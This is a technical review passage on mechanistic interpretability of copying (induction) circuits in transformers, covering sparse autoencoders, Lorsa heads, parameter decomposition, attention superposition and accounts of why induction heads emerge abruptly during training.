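Feature-extraction methods split a network's activations or weights into many simple parts, in the hope that each part has one function. They are hard to check on ordinary text because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. A method can return hundreds of sensible-looking parts and still miss how the model works. A copying circuit allows a stricter check because researchers already know roughly what a method should find: a record of each previous token, a match against the current token, and a prediction of the token to copy.

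The causal scrubbing results showed that the known explanation of the copying circuit is only approximate, so a method that finds something extra isn't necessarily wrong. But a method that can't recover a two-step copy is unlikely to do better on a mechanism that nobody understands.

Researchers have tried three methods on copying, and they differ in what they break up.

| Method | What it breaks up | One unit | Does it cover the matching step? |
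|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on attention outputs | What a layer's heads write | A direction in the output | No |
| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | A layer's behavior, from input to output | A very narrow attention head | Yes, with newly trained QK circuits |
| Parameter decomposition | The weight matrices | A simple piece of one matrix | Yes |

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

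Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, at the price of some interference between them. This is superposition, and it means that a single number in an activation vector usually has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to attention layers. Their input $z$ is what the heads of one layer have gathered at a position: each head's weighted average of value vectors, joined end to end. The autoencoder approximates it as

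$$\hat z = b + \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top z).$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. (The formula for $f_i$ leaves out a constant.) The usual training loss for a sparse autoencoder is

$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(z).$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to 0 on any given token. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

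The clearest results on copying come from GELU-2L, a two-layer language model. The autoencoder for its second layer had about 16,000 features, with an average of 12 active at a time. Replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 13% as much as replacing them with zeros did.

One feature responds to induction for the token `board`. It is active on the second `black` in "blackboard: shared black", where `board` is the token to copy. Kissane and colleagues found that on a repeated sequence of random tokens, the feature was active only where `board` came next, which suggests that it doesn't respond to induction in general. A high probability of `board` also wasn't enough to activate it. In a sentence about a student running her fingernails on a chalkboard, the model confidently predicts `board` after "chalk" from general knowledge, but the feature stayed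 inactive until the researchers added an earlier mention of a chalkboard.

The feature's causes and effects also match what we would expect of an induction feature. A single induction head accounts for 94% of the variation in its strength, and the input comes mostly from earlier `board` tokens. When the researchers ablated the feature, 82% of the resulting increase in loss fell on examples where `board` was the correct next token. Weak activations were less specific, which Kissane and colleagues attribute partly to a dictionary too small for all the model's features.

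They then looked for more features of this kind. Each direction $d_i$ consists of one slice per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. They selected 586 other features for which the same induction head's slice made up at least 60% of the total length. For each feature, they took the token whose logit it raises most and sampled 200 texts containing that token. A feature passed in a text if it was inactive before the first appearance of a token pair ending in that token and active before later appearances of the same pair. Of the 586 features, 450 passed in more than 60% of their texts, compared with 3 of 500 control features to which this head contributed little.

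The features were selected using only the weights and tested using only behavior, so the result isn't circular. The controls were weak, though, because there is no reason to expect most features written by other heads to follow this pattern. Features that predict a specific token without induction would have been stronger controls.

These features describe what the head delivers. They don't explain how it finds the right position. The contributions to a feature at position $t$ add up over heads $h$ and earlier positions $j$:

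$$w_i^\top z_t = \sum_h \sum_{j \le t} a^h_{tj}\; w_{i,h}^\top v^h_j,$$

where $w_{i,h}$ is the slice of $w_i$ for head $h$. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to an earlier `board`, whose value vector would contribute 6 to the feature at full attention. The contribution is then 5.4. This traces the feature to the right token, but it takes the 90% as given. A head that reached the same token by tracking positions would produce the same feature. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal research update from Anthropic, make the same complaint: attention-output features don't help with the question of how attention patterns form.

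One head with one QK circuit writes most of each of the 450 features, so they should not be counted as 450 separate mechanisms. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionary has only 16,000 entries, so there could not be a separate feature for every token. A larger dictionary would probably contain more of these features, even though the model would be the same.

The method can still suggest differences between heads. GPT-2 small has several induction heads that look redundant. The features led Kissane and colleagues to suspect that some of these heads respond mainly when a long run of tokens repeats and others when only a short one does, and a separate analysis supported this. This finding fits the evidence that copying models match on several tokens, but here different heads handle different lengths.

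### Lorsa: thousands of narrow heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, kept the attention step in their method. They replaced each attention layer with a much wider one and trained it to give the same output for the same input. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, they replaced the 12 heads of each layer with about 6,000, of which only 64 can contribute at any position. Each new head reads one number from every earlier position and writes along one direction:

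$$s^h_t = \sum_{j \le t} a^h_{tj}\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \mathrm{Lorsa}(x)_t = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} s^h_t\, w_o^h.$$

The training loss is the squared difference from the original layer's output,

$$\lVert \mathrm{Lorsa}(x) - \mathrm{Attention}(x) \rVert^2.$$

It has no penalty on the number of active heads. Sparsity comes from keeping only the $K$ heads with the largest $s^h_t$.

Several of the new heads perform induction for a narrow set of tokens, such as last names, abbreviations or the `ve` in contractions. He and colleagues examined one for `you` in detail. It reads from positions that hold `you` or `your` and raises the logits of various forms of `you`. Let X be a word that often comes before `you`, such as `thank` or `with`. The head's attention depends mainly on "the current token is X" at the query position, and on "the previous token is X" and "the current token is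 `you`" at the key position. This analysis includes the matching step, which output features leave out. The researchers measured these influences only where the head was active, which is mostly where `you` is the token to copy, so the result doesn't show that the QK circuit handles only `you`.

Lorsa heads share QK circuits in groups of 64, so this head's QK circuit isn't unique to it. Giving every head its own full-sized QK circuit would have taken too many parameters, and making the circuits smaller than those of the original heads hurt performance badly. He et al. suggest that some attention functions, such as induction, need many QK dimensions.

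A short argument shows why one dimension isn't enough. A one-dimensional QK circuit gives each token a query number $u$ and a key number $v$, and the attention score is their product. Suppose `A`, `B` and `C` should each score 5 when matched with themselves. At least two of the three query numbers have the same sign, say those of `A` and `B`. Then $u_A v_B$ and $u_B v_A$ are both positive, and their product is

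$$(u_A v_A)(u_B v_B) = 25.$$

At least one of them is therefore 5 or more, so some wrong match scores as high as the right one. A circuit that matches three or more tokens by identity needs at least two dimensions, and many more to separate the tokens of a large vocabulary cleanly.

He et al. also decomposed a whole two-layer transformer. They used Lorsa for the attention layers and, for the MLPs, transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input through sparse features. They then traced an induction prediction backward, looking for the pairs of features that contributed most to each attention score, and produced a graph of the induction circuit across both layers. This result bears most directly on the known answer, but it is a single example, and they don't report how much of the model's behavior the graph explains. Elsewhere they say that their early attempts to find Lorsa heads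 connected by Q- or K-composition failed.

Lorsa also learns its attention patterns from scratch, and it only has to reproduce the layer's output. In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance unexplained when its QK circuits started from random values, and 12.4% when they were fixed to the original model's. The new patterns may separate functions that the original heads mix together. They may also produce a similar output through a computation the original model doesn't use, and the reconstruction error can't distinguish these possibilities.

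### Splitting the weights of an induction model

Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by breaking up the original weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* applies a version called stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) to a two-layer model with one head per layer. The model learned the special-token task described earlier, in which the answer to `c w S g p b S` is `g`.

SPD writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as a sum of rank-one subcomponents $U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top$, each of which reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction. For every input, a small network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c^l$, a number between 0 and 1, and SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between $g_c^l$ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be scaled by any number between 0 and 1, which should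 not change the output.

In outline, training minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_l \Big\lVert W^l - \sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top \Big\rVert^2, \qquad \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l(x)|^p, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x \mid W'),\, f(x \mid W)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $W'$ stands for the randomly reduced weights, and $f$ is the model's output. The first term requires the subcomponents to add up to the original matrices. The second keeps the number of important subcomponents small. The third, a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ), keeps the output the same when the unimportant subcomponents vary.

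| Matrix | Subcomponents used | Where they matter in `c w S g p b S` |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer queries | 1 | `g` |
| First-layer keys | 1 | The first `S`, and sometimes other tokens |
| First-layer values | 1 | The first `S` |
| Second-layer queries | 1 | The final `S` |
| Second-layer keys | 1 | `g` |
| Second-layer values | 11 | `g`, about 5 at a time |

This is the expected two-step circuit, in which the first layer marks `g` as the token after `S` and the second layer copies it. The decomposition also shows that the first head finds the previous token through its key matrix, which aligns each token's representation with the position encoding of the next position. Removing the position encoding from the query at `g` reduced its attention to `S` from 100% to 9%.

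One subcomponent for each query and key matrix is enough in this task because `S` is a fixed marker. The first layer only has to record whether a token came right after `S`, and one direction can represent that. The model never has to distinguish "the previous token was `A`" from "the previous token was `B`", so the result confirms the route that information takes through the two layers but doesn't test the argument that matching by token identity needs several dimensions. In a task where any token can repeat, such as a segment planted in noise, the first-layer values and the second-layer queries and keys should all need more subcomponents.

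The second-layer values have to distinguish tokens, because any of 128 tokens could follow `S`. The researchers give this as the probable reason for the 11 subcomponents, and the numbers are consistent with it. There are 462 ways to choose 5 of the 11 subcomponents, so each token could correspond to a different combination, even without differences in how strongly each subcomponent is active. A sparse autoencoder on the same layer might well return a separate feature for each token. Both descriptions could be accurate, because each of the autoencoder's features would correspond to a combination of subcomponents.

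The subcomponents add up to the original weights almost exactly, with a mean squared error of $3 \times 10^{-9}$. When only the important ones are active, the output differs from the original by a KL divergence of about $10^{-4}$. The attention patterns agree well in the second layer, with a divergence of 0.002, but not in the first, where it is 0.385. This is probably because the first-layer query subcomponent is active only at `g`. Without a query, a head attends evenly to everything, whereas the original head may well attend to the previous token at every position. The difference does not affect the last token, the only one that the training and the decomposition took into account. Someone who looked only at the decomposition could conclude that the first head acts only after `S`, even if it is a general previous-token head.

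### Tougher ablations and a language model

SPD tests random settings of the unimportant subcomponents, which can miss combinations that would break the model. For example, two subcomponents may push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output. Random settings will sometimes expose such a pair, but with thousands of subcomponents they rarely include the most damaging combinations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the worst settings by gradient ascent and train the decomposition to withstand them, a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Its loss keeps the random tests and adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, which discourages merging unrelated functions. They say that no earlier application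 of SPD had measured how well a decomposition survives such a search. That includes the induction model, so its figure of $10^{-4}$ shows only that the unimportant parts are unnecessary under milder tests.

Researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into subcomponents. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, of which about 205 were important at each token. Randomly ablating the others raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84. The decomposition was fairly robust to 20 steps of adversarial search, with a KL divergence of 0.83, but not at all robust to 160 steps, when the divergence reached 25.

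In one example from Bushnaq and colleagues, the model gives `her` a probability of 59% after "The princess lost". When they searched for the fewest subcomponents that preserve this prediction, without adversarial tests, they found six, which gave `her` a probability of 90%. Under adversarial ablation of everything else, that probability fell below 0.05%. A search that included adversarial tests kept 150 subcomponents. The six were enough to produce the answer, but they left out the parts that suppress competing answers. An induction circuit extracted by keeping only what is enough for copying could leave out such parts too.

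The most relevant finding for copying is that several heads in the second layer share previous-token behavior. By the usual score, one is the clear previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token one place back, but several others also attend there more than to most positions. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, important on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens respectively, together produce this behavior across the heads. Their interaction is strongest at short distances. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while ablating other query subcomponents had no visible effect.

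Bushnaq and colleagues then asked whether these heads all move the same information. The subspaces of the residual stream that the heads read from overlap about as much as random subspaces would, or slightly less. They take this as weak evidence that the model uses several heads to read more information than one head could, which would make it easier to pass a token's whole identity through narrow heads.

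The study doesn't cover the second half of copying. Bushnaq and colleagues had not yet examined how attention subcomponents in different layers work together, so they had not decomposed a complete induction circuit in this model.

### Attention superposition

The idea that a layer can spread one function over several heads, while each head takes part in several functions, is called attention superposition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) demonstrates it in a toy model. The researchers generated data from five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern $A_k$ and OV matrix $W_k$. They then trained a model to imitate all five with only two heads. Head $h$ uses a mixture of the five patterns and the same mixture of the five matrices, with weights $m_{hk}$. Multiplying this out shows what the two heads compute together:

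$$\sum_{h} \Big(\sum_k m_{hk} A_k\Big) X \Big(\sum_l m_{hl} W_l\Big)^{\!\top} = \sum_{k,l} (m_k \cdot m_l)\; A_k X W_l^\top,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the residual stream at each position, and $m_k$ is the pair of weights for feature $k$. The terms with $k = l$ are the wanted ones. The others are interference, in which the model moves information along one feature's pattern but processes it with another feature's matrix. Two heads allow only two pairs of weights at right angles, so five features must interfere. If the five pairs were unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, the unwanted terms would have weights of 0.31 or -0.81.

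When the OV matrices were sparse, interference seldom did damage, and the trained weights resembled those in earlier toy models where a few neurons store many features. The researchers tended not to see this superposition when the OV matrices were dense.

The toy model shows that superposition can be useful, but it makes mixing attention patterns easier than it is in a real transformer. The model is given the five patterns and can add or subtract them freely. A real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys, and its attention weights can't be negative.

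Two heads can also share a task without superposition. For example, one head might copy all earlier tokens while another attends only to the wrong candidates and lowers their logits. Neither head solves the task alone, but each can be fully described on its own, the first as a copying head and the second as a negative copying head. A researcher who looked only at the final answer could mistake this for superposition. To show superposition, a study needs evidence that individual heads mix several functions, as well as evidence that several heads contribute to one function.

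Jermyn and colleagues looked for evidence of attention superposition in an 18-layer language model, using a method that gives each feature its own weighted combination of the existing heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the method needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The features also became harder to interpret, because they more often linked unrelated tokens. The researchers say these results make them think attention superposition is moderately more likely, but ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

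Induction features were among the more orderly cases, relying mostly on known induction heads. Several often used nearly the same combination of heads, so they seemed to share an attention pattern and differ only in what they copied. In a similar analysis, researchers found that induction could also extend across layers. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contain the model's clearest induction heads. For the same error, it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders.

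### Is the head the right unit?

In a copying model with one head per layer, the head is the whole attention layer, so the question of whether a feature comes from one head or several hardly arises. With more heads, the evidence is mixed. A single head wrote nearly all of the `board` feature in GELU-2L, but a feature in the same layer for questions starting with "Which" depended on three heads. He et al. calculated how many original heads are needed to account for 90% of each Lorsa head. About half needed one, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. Their Lorsa head for `you` divides almost equally between two original heads, even though one contributes over six times as much to induction overall as the other.

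After inspecting the features of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90% of the heads have multiple unrelated functions. A head with a high induction score may therefore do other things too.

Heads still belong in the description because softmax acts separately in each head, on the sum of everything that contributes to that head's scores. A query subcomponent that spans six heads contributes to six separate softmaxes, and it can determine where one head attends but be outweighed by other contributions in another. Any account of where a model attends has to include this step, whatever units it uses for the weights.

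The choice of unit also depends on how a method measures simplicity. Lorsa heads can copy along only one direction, so Lorsa has to split induction into many heads. Jermyn and colleagues tried a similar replacement layer with a penalty designed to avoid this. For each head, the penalty multiplies a measure of the QK circuit's size by the same measure of the OV circuit's size, and raises the product to a power between 1/2 and 1. With a power of 3/4, a single induction head that matches 16 directions and copies 16 directions, each of size 1, has a penalty of $(16 \times 16)^{3/4} = 64$. Splitting it into 16 heads that each match all 16 directions but copy only one gives a total of $16 \times 16^{3/4} = 128$, so the penalty favors one head. For 16 unrelated rules of the form "if `A` appeared earlier and the current token is `C`, predict `B`", the penalty favors splitting, because one large head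 would again have a penalty of 64 while 16 small heads would total only 16.

This seems closer to how people describe the two cases. The researchers found heads that appeared to perform induction, but the results were messy and the training was hard to improve. They have since turned to the matching step directly, with an approach they call QK diagonalization. It gives a head a list of query features and a list of key features, and allows only features with the same number to interact. An ideal induction head already has this form. Query feature 1 would be "the current token is `A`", key feature 1 would be "the previous token was `A`", and so on through the vocabulary. A small model trained on random letters, where any letter can repeat, would be a good first test because the right list of pairs is known in advance.

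## Why does the ability to copy appear suddenly in training?

A transformer often shows almost no ability to copy for a long time, then learns to copy within a short stretch of training. Most explanations start from the structure of the induction circuit, in which a later head reads what a previous-token head writes. Each head is of little use until the other works. Training changes each weight according to how much a small change to it would lower the loss, so both heads can improve very slowly until each is strong enough to make the other useful.

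### The phase change in language models

Olsson and colleagues saw a sudden change early in training in every language model they studied that had more than one layer. The models' in-context learning score, the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th, started below 0.15 nats, rose to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there until the end. The final value was about the same for models of very different sizes. In the large models, the rise came 1 or 2% of the way through training.

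Prefix-matching scores, which measure how well a head finds the token to copy, jumped in the same window. The training loss also briefly fell faster, which made a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes. No change in the training settings was scheduled during the window, and small models trained on a different dataset changed in the same way.

On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got much better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Copying explains this new error, whereas a general improvement in language modeling would not.

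This timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models might learn to combine layers in general at this stage, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. For the large models, they had only about 15 snapshots of training, so the shared timing is weaker evidence. The constant score of 0.4 nats doesn't prove that the mechanism stays the same either, because the loss at the 50th token keeps falling and an equal gain from a lower starting loss is probably harder to achieve.

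Olsson and colleagues' experiment with smeared keys, described earlier, is stronger evidence because changing the architecture also changed the timing of the phase change. The strongest evidence comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. In small models with MLPs, the result is harder to interpret because attention and MLP layers can also produce in-context learning together. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational. Larger models also have more heads, and other combinations of heads could account for more of the improvement.

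### A product of two strengths

A small calculation shows how two parts that depend on each other can produce a plateau and then a drop. Let $p$ be the strength of the previous-token head and $m$ the strength of the matching in the induction head. Suppose that copying works only to the extent of their product, and that the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - pm)^2.$$

With very small training steps, the strengths grow at the rates

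$$\frac{dp}{dt} = m(1 - pm), \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = p(1 - pm).$$

If the strengths $m$ and $p$ are both 0.01, each grows at a rate of about 0.01. If $m$ were already 1, $p$ would grow about 100 times as fast.

| Time | Product $pm$, both learning | Loss, both learning | Loss, one strength fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.462 | 0.001 |
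| 4 | 0.23 | 0.297 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.049 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

When both strengths have to be learned, the loss falls by only 1% in the first two units of time and by almost 90% between times 3 and 5. During this plateau, each strength grows steadily, multiplying by about 2.7 per unit of time, but their product is too small to affect the loss much. Starting both at 0.001 instead of 0.01 would lengthen the plateau by about 2.3 units and leave the drop just as steep. If both started at exactly 0, neither would grow. This is a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

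The illustration leaves out a lot. The circuit also needs a third part to copy the token it finds. In a real model, each strength depends on many weights, most of which act through a softmax. An untrained head spreads its attention over all earlier tokens, so it passes on a little of the right information from the start. A real model can also lower its loss with partial solutions, such as guessing among the tokens in the context.

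### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* tested this idea by clamping parts of the circuit, which means holding them at their correct values throughout training. The two-layer attention-only model received two labeled images, then had to label a third image from the same class as one of them. The labels for each sequence were drawn at random from a set of five. The model's accuracy first reached a plateau at 50%, where it gave about equal probability to the two labels in the context. Accuracy then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

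For the clamping experiments, they left only one head active in the second layer.

| Parts held fixed | Parts that learn | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| The first layer's attention pattern | The rest | About the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Much sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
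| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The sudden drop largely disappears only when a single part is left to learn, as in the last column of the previous table. The researchers conclude that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching and the copying. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy and concentrated on the other two. The main experiments had no run in which only the previous-token head had to learn, so the evidence that it would learn smoothly by itself is indirect.

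Clamping also showed why some versions of the task take longer to learn. Adding image classes delayed only the matching, and adding labels delayed only the copying, but either change delayed the whole circuit. The researchers suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they did not train a language model to test this.

All eight heads in the full model's second layer showed some induction behavior. The strongest could solve the task alone with 98% accuracy, and the other seven did about as well without it. Ablating any of the weaker heads made almost no difference. A model trained with a single second-layer head still learned the task, but somewhat later, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning even though the finished model doesn't need them.

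### How a partial solution helps

The product of two strengths can't explain how learning begins if every part is close to zero. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) traces the start of learning to a partial solution. In the paper's task, the model receives eight item-label pairs and then a query item from the same class as one of the eight. The items are random vectors, and there are 32 possible labels. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP that predicts the label.

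Accuracy first rises slowly as the model learns to guess among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32, then jumps. The first layer's attention to the previous token and the second layer's attention to the correct label both appear only at the jump.

Reddy replaced the attention layers with a formula that had three adjustable numbers, which set the attention to the previous token, the strength of the matching, and the general attention to labels. The jump remained when Reddy removed the third number. With only the other two numbers and the MLP, the model also responded to changes in the training data as the full network did.

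A further simplification gives a loss that depends on three numbers. Besides $p$ and $m$, it has $c$, which measures how strongly the output favors a label that the second head delivers. For $N$ pairs and $M$ possible labels, the loss is

$$\ln\left(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-c\,\frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}} + (M-N)\,e^{-c\,\frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}}\right), \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^p}{e^p + N}.$$

The term with $N-1$ comes from the wrong labels in the context, and the term with $M-N$ comes from the absent labels. When all three numbers are 0, the loss for 8 pairs and 32 labels is $\ln 32 = 3.47$ nats. Raising $c$ alone removes the absent labels' contribution and lowers the loss toward $\ln 8 = 2.08$ nats. The model has to find the correct pair to lower the loss further.

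$p$ affects the loss only through a term that $m$ multiplies, and $m$ only through terms that $c$ multiplies. At the start, only $c$ has a gradient. As $c$ grows, $m$ gets a gradient, and as $m$ grows, $p$ gets one. The exponentials then make each increase enlarge the next, and the loss drops abruptly at what Reddy calls a cliff.

If this is right, removing the partial solution should make copying harder to learn. Reddy tested this by putting all eight possible labels in every context, so knowing which labels were present didn't help. The last term of the loss then vanishes, and all three gradients are 0 at the start. Only two of six runs learned to find the right label, and the other four settled on a worse solution.

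The model can also solve this task by memorizing labels instead of copying them, because a class can keep the same label across sequences. More classes, more variation within each class and more examples of the query's class in the context all favored copying. Reddy's explanation is that the solution learned first brings the loss near zero, which leaves little gradient for learning the other. This would also fit Song and colleagues' finding that their model memorized segments instead of copying when the pool of segments was smaller than a threshold.

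The three-number formula leaves out random variation in training and the information the second head gets from the items. Reddy also notes that many language models use the same weights for input and output embeddings. Such a model might start with a large $c$ and skip the slow phase.

### Learning a position rule first

Wang and colleagues studied a model that has to learn a simple position rule alongside matching. Its target combines the token two places before the current one with their induction formula, which averages the tokens that followed earlier matches. They call the position rule a 4-gram rule because it predicts a token from the three before it, but it is also a form of positional copying. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight of the position rule relative to matching.

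They proved that learning has four phases. The model first removes at least 99% of the error on the position rule, while at least 99% of the error on matching remains. Matching then stays on a plateau, after which the induction head emerges. In the last phase, both errors approach zero. The length of the plateau grows in proportion to

$$\frac{(1 + \alpha)^2\, L\, \ln(1/\sigma)}{w^2},$$

where $L$ is the length of the sequence, $\sigma$ the initial size of the weights and $w$ a measure of how sharply the target matches tokens. Doubling the sequence length therefore roughly doubles the plateau. Changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 makes it four times as long, and reducing $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles it.

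Wang and colleagues give two reasons why attention by matching starts to develop more slowly than attention by position. First, the attention score for matching depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight, so it grows slowly while both are small. Attention by position depends on a single number, so it starts quickly. Second, the matching part contributes less to the initial error, especially in long sequences, so its gradient is smaller.

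In this model, the delay comes from a product inside one head, not from the previous-token head. The first layer was trained to completion before training began on the second, so the second layer had perfect information about previous tokens throughout the plateau. In the clamping experiments, however, matching was learned almost smoothly once the other parts were held fixed. The difference may come from the starting weights, which the proof assumes are very small.

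Training the layers separately is one of several strong simplifications. The inputs are random numbers instead of tokens, and only six weights can change. In the proof, the time at which matching begins to improve and the time at which it is 99% complete also grow at the same rate, so the proof doesn't establish how steep the drop between them is. Wang and colleagues report experiments with other data, other training methods and natural language that support their account.

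### Nineteen dimensions, three of which matter

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyzes a model whose two layers learn together. The input is again a list of item-label pairs followed by a query, and the items, labels and position encodings are random vectors of $D$ numbers. The model has $28D^2$ weights (114,688 if $D = 64$), but the paper proves that training can change them in only 19 independent ways, whatever the value of $D$.

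The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the items and labels in the same way produces sequences that are just as likely as the originals, so the average gradient can't favor one direction of the item vectors over another. In a block of a weight matrix that connects items to items, for instance, the gradient can only add a multiple of the identity matrix, so the block has just one number to learn, however large it is. A few blocks that handle positions have two, because the encodings of an item and its label have a fixed relation, and many blocks stay at zero. That leaves 19 numbers to learn in total.

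Only three of the 19 numbers became large in training. They correspond to previous-token attention ($p$), matching ($m$) and copying ($c$). When the researchers let only these three change, the model learned in almost the same way, but slightly faster. The other 16 therefore did not help the induction head to form.

For the model with three numbers, the paper proves that copying always emerges first, then matching, and finally previous-token attention. Bietti and colleagues found the same order. With $N$ pairs in the context, copying takes time proportional to $N$ to emerge and the other two take time proportional to $N^2$, so in long contexts, doubling the number of pairs makes the wait about four times as long.

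The square comes from the even attention of untrained heads, which also explained the order of learning in the model of Bietti and colleagues. The second head's average contains the correct label with a weight of only about $1/N$, so the gradient for copying is also about $1/N$. Matching also depends on the untrained first head to link each label to its item, which adds another factor of about $1/N$ and makes its gradient about $1/N^2$. The first head learns last, but it learns quickly because matching and copying are already in place.

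The 19-dimension result requires that all weights start at exactly zero and that each step use the average gradient over all possible data, though weights from ordinary training with random samples still had the predicted structure. The timing result also assumes that all input vectors are orthogonal and that the query always asks about the last pair. The symmetry comes from this artificial task. Words in real text differ in frequency and meaning, so the result doesn't imply a similarly small number of dimensions for a language model.

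### More data instead of more time

Lavie and colleagues ask how much training data a model needs before copying becomes the best solution. They study a single attention layer on the shift-by-one task, using a Bayesian theory. They start with a prior probability distribution over all possible attention patterns, which favors small weights, and update it using the training sequences. The most probable pattern depends on just two numbers, one for even attention to all tokens and one for attention to the previous token.

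With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumps from even attention to copying when the number of training sequences reaches about 300 in their main example. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. A calculation for a sequence of 25 tokens suggests why it happens. Suppose the correct token has an attention score of $s$ and the other 24 have 0. The correct token then gets

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + 24}$$

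of the attention, which is 10% for $s = 1$, 46% for $s = 3$ and 86% for $s = 5$. The preference for small weights imposes a penalty that grows with $s^2$, so these scores cost 1, 9 and 25 units. A small score costs something and brings almost no improvement, while a large score costs more but solves the task. Even attention and copying are therefore two separate local optima. More data makes errors more costly compared with large weights, and at some point copying becomes the better of the two. For sequences of length $L$, the number of training sequences needed grows roughly as $L(\ln L)^2$.

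Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, behaves differently. With 20 training sequences, the attention layer contributed nothing. With 100, it attended evenly to all tokens. This change is called a second-order transition because it begins continuously. The copying pattern began to appear at about 300 sequences and was sharp by 800, without a sudden jump.

The predictions closely matched networks trained with Adam, a standard training method, but for linear attention Lavie and colleagues report only the runs that reached the best solution. The theory also assumes a very wide model, strong regularization and uniformly random tokens. It covers only the first half of the induction circuit and leaves out the rule that a token cannot attend to later tokens.

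Their jump appears when comparing models trained on different amounts of data, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw a jump during single training runs. The two are related when a model sees new data at every step, but they differ because a model may have enough data for copying to be the best solution and still need a long time to find it.

Lavie and colleagues argue that nobody could use earlier measurements to predict an ability that appears through a first-order transition. This may be true of the loss in their task. In the full circuit, measurements inside the model could still help predict the jump, because Reddy saw the model learn which labels were in the context well before it happened.

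### Predictions that separate the explanations

| Study | Task | What can learn | What delays copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What needs to go right for an induction head?* | Two labeled images and a query | Two attention layers, with parts held fixed | More image classes or labels |
| Reddy | Eight labeled items and a query | Two heads and an MLP, then three numbers | No gain from guessing among the labels present |
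| Wang and colleagues | A position rule and matching | Six weights, one layer at a time | Longer sequences, smaller starting weights, more emphasis on the position rule |
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | $N$ labeled items and a query | 19 numbers, then three | More pairs |
| Lavie and colleagues | Shift by one | One attention layer | Too few training sequences |

The first four studies attribute the plateau to parts of the model that have weak gradients until something else grows, but they differ on which parts. Wang and colleagues say these can be the query and key weights of one head, while the other three studies emphasize the dependence between different parts of the circuit.

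Evidence from language models also suggests that progress continues while the loss barely changes. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training rather than concentrated at the jump. Influential samples from earlier or later stages were good substitutes for those in the 100 steps when the heads emerged. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window. This is good evidence against a special batch of data triggering the jump, although the window was too short to test the effect of a long shortage of useful samples.

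Training a two-layer model with linear attention would be a fairly easy way to test the role of softmax. If the jump comes from the dependence between heads, this model should still show it, because its parts still multiply together. If softmax is the main cause, the change should be more gradual. Lavie and colleagues call a two-layer model the natural next step for their theory.

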